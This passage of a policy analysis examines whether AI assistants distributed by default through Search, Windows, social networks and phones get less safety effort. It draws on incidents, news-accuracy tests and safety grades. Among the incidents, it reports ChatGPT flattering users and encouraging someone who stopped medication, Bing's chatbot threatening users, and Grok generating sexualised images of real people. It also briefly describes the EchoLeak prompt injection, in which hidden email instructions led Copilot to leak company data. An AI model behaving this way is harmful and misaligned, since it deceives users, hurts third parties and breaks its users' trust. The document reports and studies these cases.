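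The funding conditions are less helpful to safety. Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Amazon releases its remaining funds in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity, while Google can defer part of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets. A developer that held back a model for three months of extra testing might miss such a target and would still owe the minimum payments for computing.

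This pressure is probably weak now. Anthropic says it has always exceeded Google's revenue targets. The company had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, compared with $69.8 billion of commitments due over the following year. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that it expects to keep about $117 billion more from the listing and a private share sale. If its growth slowed for a year or two, delay would become much more expensive.

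Sharing a product can also leave each partner with too little reason to make it safe. Suppose a safety improvement costs 30 and reduces the probability of a failure by 5 percentage points. The failure would cost the developer and the distributor 500 each. The improvement is worth 50 to the two companies together but only 25 to each, so neither will pay for it alone. They need an agreement to share the cost, or a joint body that can delay a release until the improvement is made.

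### The joint Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. According to a 2023 Microsoft policy document, the companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or before either company put it into another product. The review included tests of what the model could do. By 2023, the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

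Yet Microsoft had already tested GPT-4 on the public without the board's approval. In late 2022 it tested an early version of its Bing chatbot in India, where users soon ran into strange behaviour, as Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported in February 2023. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but in June 2024 it confirmed to the New York Times that some results had come from an early version of the model and that the board had reviewed the tests only afterwards. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026 reported that OpenAI had advised against the test.

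OpenAI did not always use the safety board reliably either. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Altman had told OpenAI's directors the safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4. When one director, Helen Toner, asked for proof, she found that it had approved only one.

IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service* reports that Microsoft also released Bing Chat more widely in February 2023 despite a warning from OpenAI that it wasn't ready. Within days, Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations. In both cases, the distributor rather than the developer decided when to release the model to the public.

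Bing had only a few percent of the search market, and Microsoft was in a hurry because it saw a rare chance to take users from Google. A lack of competition is therefore not to blame for its decision to run the India test before the board approved it. New vehicle-testing garages in New York behaved similarly, bending the rules most when they had few customers. The India test was small, and the board did approve it later, but it shows that in 2022 the board could not stop a partner that went ahead without asking.

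*OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, a post on an online forum, concludes that OpenAI's own caution makes little difference if it must share its models with a less careful company, because that company can release them first. The argument depends on how quickly Microsoft gets new models and in what state. The post notes that Bing Chat did not use the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had already trained to behave better, which suggests that Microsoft did not have immediate access to everything.

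Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032, and other cloud companies can sell OpenAI's products too. A board with only two members would not cover all of these companies. The April 2026 announcement doesn't mention the board, and neither Microsoft nor OpenAI regularly publishes which models the board has reviewed, what it found or whether it has ever delayed a release. Customers therefore can't use the board's existence as evidence that a model is safe.

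## The safety and reliability record of assistants installed by default

Customers can see how assistants have behaved after release, even though they can't see a safety board's decisions. Several of the best-known failures involved features that reached people who had not asked for them. Others involved products that people had sought out, so the two groups can be roughly compared. The groups overlap, because someone who chose a product years ago still gets each update without choosing it.

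### AI answers in Google Search

On 14 May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone who searched in the United States. Users did not have to sign up and could not switch them off permanently. Within about ten days, people were sharing answers that advised eating a small rock every day and using glue to keep cheese on a pizza.

Google's head of search, Liz Reid, explained the errors on 30 May in Google's *AI Overviews*. The rock advice came from a satirical article that a geological software company had republished, one of very few web pages on the subject. The glue advice came from a forum. Google made more than a dozen changes, such as showing fewer answers to nonsensical questions and relying less on satire and forum posts. Public ridicule seems to have forced the changes, since there was no sign that people were leaving Google. The fixes were incomplete. On 12 June, *The 'Google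 bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) described the glue advice as persistent.

Google said it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. That figure covers answers that were harmful, obscene or otherwise against its rules, but not answers that were merely wrong. Google said AI Overviews were about as accurate as its older "featured snippets", but gave no figure for either.

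Google had tested the feature before release, including on a share of live searches, but Reid wrote that "there's nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature". All developers learn more about a new product once many people use it, but a start-up usually learns from people who chose to try it.

The best-documented later case concerns the same feature. In July 2026, Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, published the results of more than 2,600 Google searches made from accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15, with SafeSearch on. AI Overviews and AI Mode missed clear signs of suicidal thoughts, validated disordered eating and sometimes recommended an eating disorder helpline that had closed in 2023. AI Mode completed all 180 homework assignments it was given. When the researchers repeated history questions, more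 than four in ten answers changed substantially. More than a quarter of the cited sources were forums and social media posts, two years after Google had said it was limiting their use in answers that could mislead.

Parents and schools can turn off the Gemini chatbot but not the AI answers in Search. Three-quarters of Americans aged 9 to 17 have used AI summaries in search results. Google rejected the findings the day they appeared, according to Android Authority (2026).

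### Recall and Apple's news summaries

In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a feature for a new line of laptops called Copilot+ PCs. Recall would save a screenshot every few seconds so that the owner could later search for anything they had seen. Microsoft planned to turn it on by default. Security researchers who tried early versions found that the database of screen contents was not properly protected, so malicious software running on the PC could copy it.

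On 7 June Microsoft made Recall opt-in and added encryption, as TweakTown's *Microsoft announces Windows 11 24H2 is still coming despite Recall controversy* reports. Six days later, it removed the feature from the laptops' launch. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* attributed the decision to its "high standards for quality and security". Microsoft announced this on the day its president testified to Congress about the Chinese attack on its email service, so political pressure probably mattered too. Volunteer testers got Recall in November, and other owners of Copilot+ PCs got it in April 2025.

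Recall was a near miss because Microsoft changed the unsafe version 18 days after announcing it, before it had any ordinary users to lose. Even the opt-in version affects people who never chose it, because a PC with Recall switched on may save messages from the other person in a conversation. The messaging app Signal responded in May 2025 by blocking screenshots of its Windows program by default.

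Apple's case was about the reliability of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, which included short summaries of notifications. In December 2024, an iPhone summary under the BBC's name falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained on 13 December. More errors followed, including a summary that named the winner of a darts final before it was played. Apple first promised clearer labels, then suspended summaries for news apps, in a test version of its software on 16 January 2025 and for all users on 27 January.

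At the time, iPhone owners had to switch Apple Intelligence on to see summaries. The news organisations had no choice, and Apple attached their names to sentences they hadn't written. In the same update that withdrew news summaries, Apple turned Apple Intelligence on by default for most people with a new enough phone. When Apple brought news summaries back in September 2025, it asked users whether they wanted them and warned that a summary could change a headline's meaning.

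### A flaw in Copilot that customers could not see

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that they called EchoLeak. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, the assistant could pass private company information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May, and the researchers published their findings in June. Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

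EchoLeak is weak evidence about defaults, because the companies at risk had bought the paid version of Copilot. But it is a clear example of a safety problem that no customer could have noticed. The pressure to fix it came from outside researchers who planned to publish, which fits Jo's finding that disclosure was associated with faster patches in browsers. Even so, the fix took over three months, much longer than Google's first response to the advice to put glue on pizza.

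### Assistants inside social networks

Meta built Meta AI into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which many teenagers already used. On 14 August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. The rules permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

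A US senator opened an investigation the next day, and 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies later that month. By the end of August, Meta was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers. In January 2026 it stopped teenagers from using its AI characters (chatbots with invented personalities) until a safer version was ready, but still let them use the main assistant.

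Meta deleted the passages within days because a journalist had seen them. Even careful parents comparing Meta AI with ChatGPT could not have known that such rules existed. Bundling worsened the problem by putting the chatbots in front of teenagers who had come to Instagram for something else, but nothing in the document indicates that Meta wrote the rules because it lacked rivals.

Grok is built into Elon Musk's social network X. In late December 2025 X made it easy to have Grok edit any photograph posted there, and users began asking it to undress women and girls. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children.

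On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image-editing feature to paying subscribers, but subscribers could still use it, as could people using Grok outside X. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the UK's communications regulator and California's attorney general opened investigations. On 14 January, X announced that it would block all users from editing images of real people in revealing clothing.

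The people who asked for these images got what they wanted, but the images harmed the people in the photographs, who had not chosen to use Grok. Lenient vehicle inspections in New York similarly satisfied customers while harming others. Grok doesn't seem to have lost users over the scandal. The research firm Apptopia estimated that Grok's share of American chatbot use rose from 14 percent in December to almost 18 percent in January, helped by promotion on X. Grok is a small competitor trying to catch up with ChatGPT, so competition may have encouraged xAI to be permissive while distribution through X protected it from losing users as a result.

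### Failures of products that people chose

ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users in April 2025, nearly all of whom had sought it out. On 25 April OpenAI updated its main model, and people soon noticed that it had become excessively flattering. It praised bad business ideas and encouraged someone who said they had stopped taking medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

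OpenAI's explanation of the flattering model gives reason to doubt that user choice will produce safe assistants. One cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a trial before release, users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company trusted the positive numbers and released it. Many people would have picked the flattering model over its predecessor after comparing the two for a few minutes.

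The most serious allegations against any assistant also concern products people chose to use. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that the company had weakened its safeguards. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month later. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. The courts have not yet decided whether these claims are true.

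Microsoft rushed out Bing's chatbot to win users from Google, and gave it to people who had asked for it. It presented the chatbot on 7 February 2023, one day after Google announced its own, and over a million people joined the waiting list within two days. People could move up the list by making Microsoft's products the defaults on their PCs. In long conversations, the chatbot insulted and threatened some users, and told a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft capped conversations at five questions.

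The table compares how quickly each company acted. The time runs from the first widespread complaints, except where noted.

| Case | How people got it | Who pressed for a change | Time to the first real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | Automatically | Press and social media | About a week |
| Recall | Planned as on by default | Security researchers and press | 18 days from the announcement |
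| Apple's news summaries | With Apple Intelligence | The BBC and other publishers | Five weeks |
| EchoLeak | Bought by employers | Security researchers | Over three months from a private report |
| Meta's rules on minors | Automatically | A journalist, then politicians | Days from the journalist's questions |
| Grok's images | With X | Press, governments and regulators | Two to three weeks |
| ChatGPT's flattery | Chosen | Users and press | Three days |
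| Bing's chatbot | Waiting list | Press and testers | Ten days from the launch |

OpenAI's response to ChatGPT's flattery was the quickest, as one would expect if companies that have to win their users listen to them more closely. But OpenAI only had to restore an older model, and the flattery annoyed users who were paying attention. The faults that companies were slower to address mostly harmed others, such as the BBC or the women in the photographs. Response speed may therefore depend less on how people got the product than on whether those harmed were also its users. No company published figures suggesting that it acted because users had left.

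### Testing assistants on the news

Incidents are a poor basis for comparing assistants because journalists write about the strangest failures of the most famous companies. Testing every assistant with the same questions avoids this problem.

The largest such test of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, and told them to use each broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists judged 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing and context, and for whether the assistant separated opinion from fact or added its own opinions.

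| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The two assistants backed by a platform did worse overall than the two without one, but nearly all of the gap comes from Gemini's sourcing. Gemini often named a broadcaster without linking to the article, or linked to something irrelevant. Each of the four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18 to 22 percent of its answers. Several named Francis as the current pope weeks after he had died. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

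Copilot and ChatGPT are the most useful comparison. Copilot then relied mainly on OpenAI's models, so the two had similar technology but reached users in very different ways. Their totals differ by one percentage point, which could easily be chance with about 675 answers each. This suggests that the underlying model affects reliability much more than distribution does, at least over a year or two.

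The BBC had run a smaller version of the test in December 2024. Between that round and the second, the share of BBC answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 percent. Gemini's accuracy problems dropped from 46 to 25 percent of answers and Copilot's also fell, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. This is weak evidence against the idea that defaults made Google and Microsoft complacent, because the second round had only about 60 BBC answers per assistant and the BBC had switched from paid to free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity.

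The graders worked for broadcasters in dispute with AI companies over the use of their journalism, which may have made the graders strict about attribution. The test covered standalone chatbots, not the answers in Google Search or the summaries on an iPhone, which people receive without asking. It also left out Meta AI.

Although the models have changed several times since these tests, the EBU was still citing the results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). A newer British test, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found fewer basic errors. The fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded their answers to 22 of them. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main false claims about sensitive subjects such as asylum. However,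 the chatbots still presented old figures as current and applied rules from one part of the UK to the whole country.

### Safety grades for companies and products

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI developers. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators from published documents, test results and a survey of the companies, up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. One area, current harms, covers safety benchmarks, privacy, military use and how companies respond to incidents.

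The child-safety ratings below come from Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* and its other published assessments. Common Sense Media rates individual products on a scale from minimal to unacceptable risk.

| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Current harms | Risk to children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | Claude: moderate |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | ChatGPT: high |
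| Google | C (2.01) | C | Gemini: high; AI answers in Search: unacceptable |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D- | Meta AI: unacceptable |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | Grok: unacceptable |

The pattern looks very bad for bundled assistants. The two companies without a platform rank highest, and every product rated unacceptable reaches people through a search engine or social network they already use.

The pattern does not hold once the other four companies in the index are included. Mistral and DeepSeek, which have no large platform, had the lowest scores, at 0.33 and 0.47. Z.ai, which also has no large platform, scored 0.88, and Alibaba, which runs huge shopping sites, scored 0.87. The five developers without a platform average 1.32 and the four with one average 1.21, a trivial difference for so few companies. The index omits Microsoft and Apple, so it provides no evidence about two of the companies that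 rely most on bundling.

Company culture probably explains a lot of the differences in grades. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and xAI has advertised Grok as less restricted than its competitors. Neither attitude has much to do with distribution. Meta's low grade for current harms partly reflects a $375 million jury verdict over children's safety, in a case mainly about its social networks. Some indicators also measure agreement with the institute's own views, such as whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised.

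Children use Google and Instagram far more than Claude, which Anthropic restricts to adults. Products that reach more children attract more testing, press coverage and lawsuits. They may also be more dangerous for children, since many children will use a general assistant that wasn't designed for them.

Another problem with using the child-safety ratings for this comparison is that they count distribution as a risk. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* says that features people can't turn off "carry more weight" than avoidable ones, and that the organisation also considers how many children a product reaches. This is sensible for advising parents, but it means an unavoidable assistant can get a worse rating than an optional one that gives identical answers. The ratings therefore cannot show that defaults lead to worse answers.

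Comparing two Google products at least holds the company constant. Gemini's versions for children and teenagers were rated "high", and the AI answers in Search were rated "unacceptable". Google had built some protections for young people into the chatbot and given parents a switch, but had done less of both in Search. The gap could partly reflect the rating method, but it fits the idea that a company works harder on controls for a product people might refuse.

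Funding is another possible source of bias. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) reports that the institute behind the ratings receives funding from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation but not from Google. Common Sense Media says funders do not influence its results, and it has criticised their products too. In a test with Stanford Medicine, Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI all consistently failed to recognise mental health conditions common among young people. The problem therefore affected both assistants that teenagers choose and those they find in an app.

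The index also contains evidence that competition can weaken safety. Its reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. These companies, some with platforms and some without, are all competing to build more capable models, and Google evidently doesn't feel able to stay out of that competition even though it owns a search engine.

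### Do customers choose on safety?

Most people seem to trust assistants more than the test results justify. In BBC research published with the EBU study, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. In a Common Sense Media (2026) survey of 1,204 American children, 86 percent used AI, but more than four in ten said no parent had ever talked to them about AI safety.

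When an assistant gets the news wrong, some of the blame falls on the original news source. In the same BBC research, 42 percent of adults said they would trust the source less if an AI summary of it contained errors. In the earlier investment example, this shift in blame reduces *L*, the developer's own loss from a failure.

People's behavior is better evidence than their survey answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American App Store within weeks of its release, despite warnings about its security and its transfer of data to China. Several governments banned it from official devices. DeepSeek's popularity and Grok's growth during the image scandal suggest that few consumers make safety a condition of using an assistant.

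One large exception came at the end of February 2026, when many people deleted ChatGPT, and Claude reached the top of the App Store. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI had signed its own agreement with the Pentagon. People were reacting to a public dispute about principles, which is much easier to follow than how often an assistant leaks emails. But their reaction shows that a sizeable group will switch for ethical reasons when news coverage makes the difference between two companies obvious.

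Business customers say they care more about safety. When the investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 American IT decision-makers in 2024, 46 percent of those who had changed AI models gave security and safety as a reason, slightly more than cited price or performance. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, which markets itself on safety, and respondents probably took "security" to mean protecting their own companies' data. In a Gartner survey the same year, about 40 percent of IT leaders had delayed Microsoft 365 Copilot by at least three months because they feared it would show employees documents they weren't supposed to see.

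The US House of Representatives banned Copilot from staff computers in March 2024 because of the risk of leaks, and began introducing it in September 2025 with extra legal and data protections. In December 2024 SURF, which buys software for Dutch universities, advised them not to use Microsoft 365 Copilot after an assessment found four high privacy risks. Microsoft made changes, and by September 2025 SURF no longer considered any of the risks high.

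SURF is the clearest case of a customer making an assistant safer by threatening not to buy it. It could do so because it had specialists who knew what to ask, it represented many universities, and Copilot was a separate purchase. An ordinary household has none of these advantages. A small business probably has no specialist either, so size may matter more than whether the customer is a business.

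Organisations also push mainly for safeguards that protect themselves. SURF's assessment concerned the personal data of students and staff, and the House was worried about its own documents. Neither had much reason to ask whether Copilot would help a stranger commit fraud.

Bundling makes AI features harder to refuse, but not always impossible. In February 2026 the European Parliament switched off the built-in AI features on its members' and staff's work devices because it could not be sure what data those features sent to outside servers. Its IT department could do this for everyone at once, but a school has no setting to turn off the AI answers in Google Search.
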